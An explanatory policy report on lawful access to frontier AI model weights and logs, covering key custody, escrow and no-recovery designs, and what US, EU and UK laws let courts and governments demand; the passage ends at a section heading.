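# Lawful access to AI model weights and logs: escrow compared with designs in which no one can decrypt

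## What are model weights and logs, and who can open them today?

Lawful access means access to data that the law compels or authorises, for example through a warrant, a discovery order in a lawsuit or a regulator's request. Governments and technology companies have argued about it for decades, mostly over encrypted telephones and messages. The same argument now applies to records held by companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. These records are the models' weights, which are the models in stored form, and the logs of what people asked the models and what the models did.

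A party that stores such records is their custodian, whether or not it can read them. A custodian can keep the means of opening the records itself, or use escrow, which places that means with others who may use it only under stated conditions. It can also adopt a no-recovery design, in which no custodian, vendor or authority can decrypt the records. Some versions leave the user a key, while others leave no key at all. Very little has been written specifically about escrow of model weights. Most of the evidence on how these designs fail comes from encryption policy and applies to AI only by analogy.

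### Weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic, and training sets them. California's law on frontier AI developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model transforms inputs into outputs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, contrasts weights with a developer's know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can gather on a few secured servers, which makes them unusually easy to secure and also easy to hand over.

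A model with one trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up two terabytes when each is stored in two bytes, and a single ordinary drive can hold that. Compression can make the file smaller. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's description, *Kimi K3*. At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot AI stores them in a compressed format, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter.

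Anyone who has this file and the code to run it has the model. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that people who hold a model's weights can run it on their own or rented machines without sending any data to the developer, which reduces the developer's ability to monitor misuse. The developer also cannot take back a copy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, proposes a physical cap on the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold weights. Because the file is so large, the cap would make copying it out slow. At an illustrative one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take about 23 days. The cap would not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the draft adds guarded rooms and two-person rules.

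Anyone can open the weights of Kimi K3. For a closed model, the developer decides which machines and staff can open them. California's law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders, but this requirement doesn't give outsiders access to the weights.

### Logs

Logs are stored records of a model's inputs, outputs and actions. They come in several kinds, under different terms.

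Consumer chats are the most familiar logs. Some business customers can buy zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs, but The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that this never applied to OpenAI's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic also keeps prompts and outputs from its consumer plans.

Most business traffic arrives through an API, the interface by which a customer's software calls a model. OpenAI's developer documentation describes two stores of data from this traffic. Abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law requires. "Application state" is the data a feature needs to work, such as the earlier turns of a conversation, and for many features OpenAI keeps it until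 the customer deletes it. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

Anthropic moved towards longer retention in June 2026 and now stores traffic to its strongest models for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company does this because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. By November, Anthropic had added Claude Fable 5.2 to the list in *Covered Models*, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers.

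An agent, a model that carries out a task by using tools, leaves a more scattered record. Two or three custodians may each hold part of it, and some of it may already be gone. Under OpenAI's terms, the state of an agent endpoint lasts until someone deletes it, and customers cannot put that endpoint under zero data retention. Data that a model sends to a tool run by another company falls under that company's retention policy. The temporary containers in which a model runs code disappear when they expire.

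Developers also use their models internally for research, coding and testing, sometimes before release. The retention terms described above apply to customers' traffic and don't cover these internal logs. Under California's law, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but the logs themselves stay with the company.

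Training records are logs only in a looser sense, because they describe how the weights were produced rather than what the finished model did. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical set: the training configurations, data mixtures and training code released with the model. Closed developers hold equivalent records but seldom publish them.

### Two layers of keys

Almost all of this material is encrypted on disk, which is called encryption at rest. This encryption usually involves two layers of keys, and Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the procedure.

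1. The storage software generates a random data key, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and encrypts the file with it.
2. A separate key service encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a master key.
3. The software stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted file and throws away the unwrapped one.
4. To read the file later, the software sends the wrapped key back. The service checks that the caller has permission, unwraps the data key and returns it, and the software decrypts the file.

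The master key never leaves the service, which commonly keeps it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs operations with a key but does not export it. The service receives only small pieces of data. Google's, for example, accepts at most 64 kibibytes per request, which is enough for a key but far too little for a model.

Weights can be protected in the same way. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for running models on chips outside data centres, the developer encrypts each model's weights under a random 256-bit key and encrypts that key so that only one device can decrypt it. The device's private key is stored in fuses on the chip, where ordinary software cannot reach it, so a copied file cannot be used on any other machine.

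One master key can wrap any number of data keys, so whoever controls it can open everything those keys encrypt. That control is also easy to transfer. AWS's *About data encryption* points out that a custodian can re-encrypt the data keys without re-encrypting the raw data. To put a two-terabyte model under a new master key, a company only has to rewrite a few dozen bytes. But the new wrapping does not lock out anyone who has already kept an unwrapped data key or a decrypted copy, and this limit matters for every escrow proposal.

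A company can also be able to decrypt data without holding the key. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* describes a service in which business customers hold the master key for their stored data and OpenAI never sees that key. But OpenAI has the customer's permission to request decryptions, which the product needs to show users their old conversations. As long as that permission stands, OpenAI's systems can read the data.

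### Recovery, outside access and proof

People who ask for "access" to encrypted records may want any of three things, and the technical means for each are different.

Recovery means regaining access to stored data after the usual key or route is lost or withheld. OpenAI warns customers who manage their own keys that if they lose one, attaching a new key will not bring the data back. A company can guard against this by keeping a spare key in a safe, without involving any outsider.

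A court or regulator may need the records when the holder doesn't want to produce them, so a spare key kept by the holder may not help. For an outsider to have access, someone else must have a key or a copy of the records, or the law must be able to compel the holder to use its own key.

It is possible to check whether a record has been altered without being able to read it. AWS explains that its key service computes an authentication tag along with the encrypted data, and that the tag shows whether the data has changed since. But with the usual shared-key methods, anyone who holds the key can alter the record and compute a new valid tag, so the tag protects a log against outsiders but not against the company that wrote it. A hash commitment can reveal changes by the company too. The company runs the file through a function that produces a short fingerprint and deposits the fingerprint with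 someone else the same day. Any later change to the file will produce a different fingerprint. If the company fingerprints the encrypted file, the person checking it learns nothing about the contents. A hash commitment cannot show that the log was complete or truthful when the company made it.

An auditor who only needs to detect tampering can check a cryptographic fingerprint of the files and doesn't need the decryption keys. A company can protect itself against its own mistakes without giving anyone else access. Proposals that combine these two goals with lawful access tend to require more decryption than their purpose needs.

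### Four arrangements for the key

In the most common arrangement, the custodian holds the key. Google Cloud encrypts customers' stored content by default, and an internal Google service holds the master keys. Anthropic likewise holds the keys to the logs it retains, unless the customer chooses to use its own key. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, and a tamper-proof record notes each access. A company can change such access rules, and a court can override them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, warns against confusing a promise that employees cannot see data with a claim that the company's systems cannot. It also reports that the court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case made OpenAI keep conversations it would otherwise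 have deleted, including ones that users had erased themselves.

Under escrow, a record can be opened only if parties other than its custodian agree. The clearest example for weights is a proposal that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, made to the NTIA in *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*. It suggested that a company load its model into protected hardware and share control with a national regulator and an ethics committee. The hardware would permit a use only if two of the three approved, much like threshold schemes that split a key among several holders. OpenMined acknowledged that no complete system of this kind existed. Its version would also govern the use of the model without ever releasing the file, which is a narrower power than most people mean by escrow.

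Where only the user holds the key, the custodian cannot open the stored data without the user's cooperation. OpenAI's customer-held master key is one example, subject to the qualification about standing permission. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan that goes further for business customers. Monitoring logs would stay in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, and Anthropic's automated systems would scan them and send any warning to the customer. A customer such as a bank or hospital would then be the custodian, so anyone who wants the logs would have good reason to start there.

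In the last arrangement, nobody holds the key. If one of OpenAI's customers permanently revokes its master key, the data keys cached in memory expire within about an hour. The encrypted data still exists after that, but no one can read it. OpenAI calls this data "shredded". Zero data retention has much the same effect. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request, so there is nothing to decrypt. Shredded data, unlike data that was never kept, becomes readable again if someone finds a forgotten copy of the key.

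### Data in storage and data in use

Everything so far concerns data at rest. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, distinguishes protecting data at rest from protecting it as it crosses a network and from protecting it while a processor computes on it, which is the hardest of the three.

Model weights are hard to protect because ordinary use requires decrypting them. Thiergart and colleagues write that training, fine-tuning, running the model to answer a request, and studying its inner workings all need direct access to the weights. They note that the data has to be unencrypted during the computation, which makes the processor itself a target. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls weights "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used", and says the need to keep them available online sets them apart from other valuable software.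 An enclave, a part of a processor that shields data from the machine's own operator, can limit who can see the decrypted weights, but something must still decrypt them for as long as the model is in service.

A service needs to decrypt logs mainly while they are recent. Anthropic monitors a rolling window of recent traffic, and services also decrypt old conversations when users reopen them. After the monitoring window has passed, the service has no reason to open a record unless a user wants it back. Similarly, nobody needs to decrypt the weights of a retired model to run it. A company could destroy every key to last year's monitoring logs without its customers noticing. But it has to keep either a key to the weights of any model in service or an unencrypted copy of them, or it would lose the model the next time its servers restarted.

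## What can courts and governments demand, and does it matter whether the holder can decrypt?

A court or government can order a company to hand over something that already exists, such as a file, a set of conversations or a key. A company that cannot decrypt its records can usually satisfy such an order by handing over the encrypted copy. A government can also try to make a company build a new means of access. Few laws clearly authorise that, and the best-known American attempt, against Apple in 2015 and 2016, ended before any appeal court ruled on it.

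For AI companies, lacking a key matters mostly for logs, because a developer can decrypt the weights of any model it has in service. Legislators wrote most of these powers before frontier models existed, and courts have said little about how they apply to weights, so lawyers have to infer much of their scope from the wording.

### Civil discovery

In a US federal lawsuit, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand documents and electronically stored information in the other's "possession, custody, or control". Rule 45 lets them subpoena the same kinds of material from people and organizations outside the lawsuit. The rules cover data stored in any medium, which is broad enough to include weights and logs. The material must be relevant and the demand proportionate to the case, and a judge can restrict who sees trade secrets.

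A litigant would still struggle to obtain weights this way. Running a model reveals more about whether it reproduces a copyrighted book than having the file does. Rule 34 allows a party to test or sample what the other side holds, so a judge could order supervised tests on the developer's machines without making the developer hand over the weights. Courts in software cases often treat source code similarly, letting the other side's experts read it on an isolated computer.

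Under Rule 34, a company must translate data into a "reasonably usable form" where necessary, so a company with the key has to decrypt. The obligations of a company without the key depend on the meaning of "control", which federal courts define differently. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the material, and others ask whether it has the practical ability to do so. A court that applies the practical-ability test could order OpenAI to decrypt data encrypted under a business customer's master key while OpenAI still has the customer's standing permission to use that key. Once the customer revokes the key, the party seeking the data has to pursue the customer.

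Escrow would also raise the question of whether the developer controls the key. If the developer could recall its key from an escrow agent at will, a court would probably treat the key as the developer's own. If releasing the key required the consent of two independent parties, the developer could argue that it did not control the key, but a litigant could subpoena those two parties.

Discovery generally does not require anyone to create records, but a judge can order a company to stop deleting them, as one did with ChatGPT conversations in 2025. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted present inability to comply as a defence to civil contempt, but it put the burden of producing evidence on the person who claims it. A company that relies on a no-recovery design would therefore want proof that no copy of the key survives. The defence is far weaker if the company destroys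 the key after its duty to preserve evidence has begun, because courts can punish the loss.

If only users hold the key, courts and governments have to demand decryption from them. Companies cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination, so a business customer has to decrypt what it controls if ordered to. An individual facing prosecution can sometimes invoke it. The highest courts of Massachusetts and New Jersey have allowed orders requiring a suspect to enter or disclose a passcode, while those of Pennsylvania and Indiana have refused them.

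### Warrants and subpoenas

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how federal and state authorities obtain customers' data from the companies that carry or store it. Investigators normally need a warrant for the contents of messages and a court order, which has a lower standard, for most other records. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as a customer's name and means of payment. Investigators can make a company preserve what it has for 90 days, and then for another 90, without a judge's approval. Since 2018 the Act has expressly covered data that a provider controls anywhere in the world.

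The services the Act covers include "computer storage or processing services" offered to the public. Consumer chatbots seem to fit that definition, though the question is largely untested. If they do, the Act also bars the provider from giving the contents of chats to a private litigant who has only a subpoena. If the Act doesn't cover them, investigators can still use an ordinary search warrant or a grand jury subpoena. They would need one of those for weights either way, because weights are the developer's own property, not the contents of a customer's account.

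The Act has no clause that requires decryption, so a provider that holds only encrypted data can hand it over still encrypted. But investigators may also ask for the key. In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one user of Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users, and obtained a warrant for the keys that protected every user's traffic. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied the keys as eleven pages of tiny print. After the court imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, he handed over usable copies and closed the service. A federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014 because Levison had not raised his main objections in time. It did not decide whether the government may demand a key that opens everyone's data. An AI company that used one master key for many customers' logs would face the same open question.

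### Wiretap law and its decryption clause

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out authorised wiretaps. But under 47 U.S.C. 1002(b)(3), a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communication, or ensure that the government can, unless the carrier provided the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt the communication". A carrier that designs its service so that it never has the key therefore has no duty to decrypt under this clause.

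AI companies are probably outside CALEA. The Act exempts "information services", which it defines as offering a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" and otherwise handling information, and this nearly describes a chatbot. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network, so an AI company that offered such a telephone service might come under the Act for that service alone. Even then, CALEA covers intercepting communications as they happen and gives no access to weights or old logs. It matters to AI companies indirectly, because a judge in one of the Apple cases treated it as evidence of what Congress had declined to require.

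### The All Writs Act and the Apple cases

The All Writs Act of 1789 allows federal courts to issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" and consistent with "the usages and principles of law". In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on the company was, and whether the FBI needed its help.

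The government relied on that case when it sought Apple's help with locked iPhones. Investigators in California had a warrant for a phone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in 2015. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off this protection and let the FBI try passcodes electronically. Apple did not have the passcode, but the phone would accept new system software only with Apple's cryptographic signature, so no one else could easily supply that software. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It contested the order, and the government dropped the case in March after an outside party unlocked the phone.

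The New York case involved an older iPhone that belonged to a suspected drug dealer. Apple could extract data from that model without the passcode and had done so for investigators many times. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein nevertheless refused to order Apple to help. He reasoned that courts cannot use the Act to grant a power that Congress has considered and withheld, and he pointed to CALEA's exemption for information services. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him describing the request as one for "authority that Congress chose not to confer". Orenstein added that he would have refused even if the Act applied, because Apple was too remote from the crime, the burden was unreasonable, and the government had not shown that it needed the help. Prosecutors appealed, then withdrew when someone supplied the passcode.

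Two magistrate judges reached opposite results, and neither decision binds other courts. The cases show that a company can lack the key and still be the only party able to weaken the data's protection. An AI company that kept logs or weights in protected hardware would be in Apple's position if the hardware accepted any update the company signed. If nobody could change the hardware's software, or if every copy of the key were gone, nothing a court ordered the company to build would help.

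### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government a firmer basis for compulsion than the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in other laws. Congress wrote the 1950 Act expressly to let the president direct private industry. Title I allows the president to put government orders ahead of a company's other work, and agencies use this power routinely. It also allows him to make a company accept a contract, and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. Rozenshtein notes that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

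On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January Hegseth had directed that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Rozenshtein argues that the strength of the government's case depends on how far its demand departs from what Anthropic already sells.

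The government could easily defend a demand for priority access to the existing service, and nobody disputed that access. A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions would be harder to defend. The government could argue that the model and its weights stay the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic could answer that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so this would be a new product, and the Act's regulations by default let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

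An order to retrain Claude without its built-in restraints would look much more like a demand for a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that the government could make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make only if Congress had clearly said so. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under ambiguous laws. If a developer's training choices count as expression, forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment.

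None of these demands would require Anthropic to give the Pentagon its weights. By Rozenshtein's reasoning, demanding the weights would also resemble demanding a new product, since a developer that sells only access doesn't give its weights to any customer. The government could reply that the weights already exist and that copying them takes no new engineering. The developer's free-speech defence would probably be weaker against a demand for weights than against a demand for retraining. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though they were considering limits on release, not compelled disclosure.

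Having no key would help a developer only if the model were retired and the developer had destroyed every key and every unencrypted copy. Title I can change who receives a product and on what terms, but an order cannot recover a file that no one can read.

Title VII of the Act also allows the government to gather information. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs, their safety tests, who held their model weights, and how those weights were protected. Title VII also lets the president require companies to keep records and open them to inspection when administering the Act calls for it. That power could cover logs, although the 2023 order required only reports.

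The February threat did not settle how far Title I reaches. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the law firm HSF Kramer reported in the summer that litigation over the designation was continuing. Rozenshtein points out that a sufficiently credible threat under the Act can change a company's behaviour without a court victory.

Title I may also be about to lapse. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding bill (Congressional Record, 2026) extended it by ten weeks, to 11 December. President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. In early December, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that Congress still had to agree on funding before that deadline.

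The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections of the Act that are permanent, and the compulsion power is not among them. The Act had already lapsed for some weeks in autumn 2025. During that lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explained that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, though they could arguably still place rated orders under some existing ones.

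A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and limit the Title I priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require a president to declare an emergency before using the priority power in a contract dispute like the one with Anthropic.

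### Access before release under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates based on their cyber capabilities. Developers would give the government "access" to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

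The order does not define "access" or mention weights. Its conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property would make sense for either a copy of the weights or an account on the developer's servers. The 30-day limit fits an account better, because a developer can close an account but cannot easily verify that a government has deleted every copy of a file.

The order therefore neither requires developers to hand over weights nor forbids them to, and the details of the framework are secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that officials had completed it, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration still had not published it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes earlier agreements under which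 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology "access to major new models", a phrase that also leaves open whether developers must hand over weights. The Service also warns that sensitive details about models, once gathered in federal systems, could attract attackers. Copies of the weights would make those systems a far more valuable target.

Under section 3(c), the order creates no mandatory licence or clearance. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act. But it can apply pressure in other ways. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to HSF Kramer, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply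 over Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it disabled the affected models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Export controls restrict who may use a model and do not give the government a copy. But HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the voluntary review. A developer under that pressure might give more access than any law could compel.

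### The European Union

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request the technical documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

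Article 92 of the EU AI Act mentions source code but not weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" may be broad enough to include weights, and an evaluator who needed to examine a model's inner workings would have a reason to ask for them. Most evaluations could be done through an API or on the provider's own machines. Under Article 101, a provider that fails to supply the information or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article has no exception for providers that lack a key, though a provider with a model in service would hardly need such an exception.

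The Act's rules on logs apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and not to ordinary chatbot conversations. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require their providers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and Article 21 gives national authorities access to a provider's logs on a reasoned request. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for many systems.

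For systems that do, a design in which nobody holds the key would probably break the law during the six months. The logs are meant to let people trace what the system did, which they can't do if no one can read them. A company could destroy the keys afterwards, unless another law or a pending case required it to keep the records.

Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one EU country send an order in a criminal case directly to a service provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days, which they can extend by 30. Orders for the contents of communications need a judge's approval and are mostly limited to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

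The Regulation covers data that a provider stores for its users, so it could reach chat logs but not weights. Whether it covers a particular AI service may depend on whether storage is a "defining component" of the service, which it arguably is when users can return to old conversations. A provider must produce or preserve the requested data whether or not it is encrypted, but the Regulation creates no obligation to decrypt it, according to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose. An AI company without the key can therefore comply by sending the encrypted logs.

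### The United Kingdom

British law goes furthest towards requiring companies to build access. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a technical capability notice with the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance. The notice requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help with future warrants. It can also require the operator to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of that operator". The minister must consider feasibility and cost, and the operator may not reveal the notice without permission.

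An operator is not exempt merely because it has no key, since the notice may require it to change its system so that it has one in future. Apple received such a notice in 2025 and withdrew an encryption feature from British users. The duty covers only protection that the operator applied or arranged, so it does not cover encryption that a customer applied before uploading the data.

The Act's definition of a telecommunications service includes helping people to create, manage or store communications. It might therefore cover a chatbot provider, though no public case has tested this. Weights would be much harder to fit into a power designed for communications data and surveillance warrants. Since amendments in 2024, a minister can also require an operator to give notice before making changes that would reduce its ability to assist. If the Act covers AI companies, one under such a requirement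 would have to warn the government before moving its logs to a no-recovery design.

A separate British law, section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, lets authorities order someone to disclose a key or decrypt data only if that person already has the key. A person who never had the key, or no longer has it, can raise that as a defence.

### What US state laws require companies to keep

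A demand for records yields little if the company never kept them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require developers to keep their weights, their users' conversations or the logs of their internal models.

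New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep detailed test results for five years after a model left service, but the governor then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's. Like California's law, the final act does not require developers to retain weights or a general record of prompts and outputs. A developer in either state can destroy the keys to its old logs without breaking these laws, though it may later have to explain an incident that those logs would have recorded.

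### The powers compared

| Power | Object | Effect of having no key |
|---|---|---|
| US civil discovery (Rules 34 and 45) | Weights and logs that already exist | The holder produces encrypted data, unless it has the right or practical ability to get the key |
| Stored Communications Act | Customers' logs, if the AI service qualifies | The holder produces encrypted data; whether investigators may demand a key that opens everyone's data is unsettled |
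| Ordinary US warrant or grand jury subpoena | Weights and logs that already exist | The holder can surrender only what it has |
| CALEA | Live communications; probably not AI services | A carrier without the key has no duty to decrypt |
| All Writs Act | Help with carrying out a warrant, possibly including new software | No sure protection if the company can still weaken the lock |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority access and changed terms; retraining and copies of weights are doubtful | No help for a model in service; relevant only to a retired model that nobody can decrypt |
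| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access to models before release; weights not mentioned | Little relevance, since the developer must be able to run the model |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91, 92 and 101 | Information and access to models, possibly including weights | No exception; the provider risks a fine |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 | Logs of high-risk systems, for at least six months | Unreadable logs would probably breach the duty |
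| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Users' stored data, if the AI service qualifies | The provider hands over encrypted data and need not decrypt it |
| UK technical capability notice | Communications and related data; probably not weights | The operator may have to build a means of access |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks and incident reports | None; neither law requires developers to keep weights or general logs |

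## How would an escrow for weights or logs work?

The parties that hold the key to an escrow, or pieces of the key, are usually called trustees. Proposals for AI describe parts of such a system, and cryptographers have worked out other parts for telephones and messages. Combined, these parts form a nine-step procedure. Suppose a developer deposits a model with three trustees, any two of whom can open it.

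1. The developer encrypts the model, and everything needed to run it, under a new random data key.
2. It splits that key into three shares, gives one to each trustee and erases the key. If the model is in service, the developer keeps a separate working copy under a different key.
3. An independent tester confirms that the encrypted file contains the right model and that the shares open it.
4. A custodian stores the encrypted file. The trustees store only their shares, so neither the custodian nor any single trustee can read the model.
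5. Someone requests access. This could be a court, a regulator, or the developer itself after losing its own copy. The request names the record, the legal basis and the intended use.
6. Each trustee checks the request separately against the escrow agreement, and at least two must approve it.
7. Those two send their shares to an isolated machine, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the file.
8. The trustees record who asked, on what authority, what they opened and who received it.
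9. The machine encrypts the file again under a fresh key and issues new shares, and the custodian deletes the old encrypted copy.

The trustees re-encrypt because the old key existed in one piece during the opening, and someone may have copied it. Re-encryption protects only the stored file, not any decrypted weights the requester took away. The escrow agreement also cannot excuse the trustees from obeying a court.

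Logs need a slightly different arrangement because new ones arrive all day, and the trustees can't meet every time the developer needs to encrypt them. Public-key encryption solves this by using one key to lock data and another to unlock it. The trustees publish the locking key and hold shares of the unlocking key. The developer encrypts each customer's logs for each day under a separate data key, then locks that data key with the trustees' public key. The trustees can therefore open one customer's logs for one day without exposing any others.

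With threshold decryption, the trustees can answer a request without rebuilding the unlocking key. Each trustee uses its share of the unlocking key to compute a partial result, and the partial results combine to give the one data key that the request covers. Because the unlocking key stays split, the trustees don't have to replace it after every request.

### What goes into the deposit

Someone who has only the weights cannot run the model. They also need the architecture, which specifies the number of layers and how the weights fit into them, and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered fragments the model takes as input. With the wrong tokenizer, the model produces gibberish. If the weights are compressed, running the model also requires the rules for expanding them.

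Reproducing how a product behaved takes more than the weights. The developer would also have to deposit the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation), the settings that control how random the answers are, and any filters that screen inputs and outputs. For an agent, it would have to add the definitions of the agent's tools. Hardware can be an obstacle too. The 1.56-terabyte download of Kimi K3 would need nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to load. Trustees who opened a deposit after ten years might have no machine that could run the model.

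Companies that hold source code in escrow for software buyers offer to check the deposit by rebuilding the program from it. The equivalent for weights is a test run. The tester loads the deposit onto machines cut off from the internet, gives the model prompts that the developer has not seen, and compares its answers with those of the live service. If the developer knew the prompts in advance, it could deposit a weaker model trained to answer them.

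The two models' answers may differ slightly even with the randomness switched off, because different chips round numbers differently and add them in different orders. A careful tester would compare the probabilities the two models assign to each next word and allow a small tolerance.

A successful test shows only that the package worked that day. To let others confirm later that the stored file is the one that passed, the tester uses the same machine to compute a hash of the package, a short fingerprint typically made with SHA-256. The tester then watches the machine encrypt the package, hashes the encrypted version, and publishes both hashes. The custodian can check the stored file against the second hash, and whoever eventually opens it can check the contents against the first.

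Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) explain in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* that a commitment has to be binding, so that its maker cannot substitute other data later, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash of unpublished weights meets both requirements well enough, because an outsider cannot guess terabytes of numbers. But a plain hash may not hide a log entry, because someone who suspects that a user typed a particular sentence can hash that sentence and compare the two hashes. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeping the number secret until someone has a right to see the entry.

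Even slight retraining changes the fingerprint, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks needs to make a new deposit each time. The fingerprint also identifies only the stored file, which may not be the one customers are using. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests confirming that the code and weights inside an enclave are the same during an evaluation as in deployment.

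The trustees also have reason for caution, because a developer could give them shares that do not fit together. Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, designed a scheme that lets each trustee verify at deposit that its piece is genuine, without learning the user's key. A simpler check is a drill in which two trustees open the deposit on an isolated machine, compare the fingerprint, and carry out the re-encryption.

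### Splitting the key

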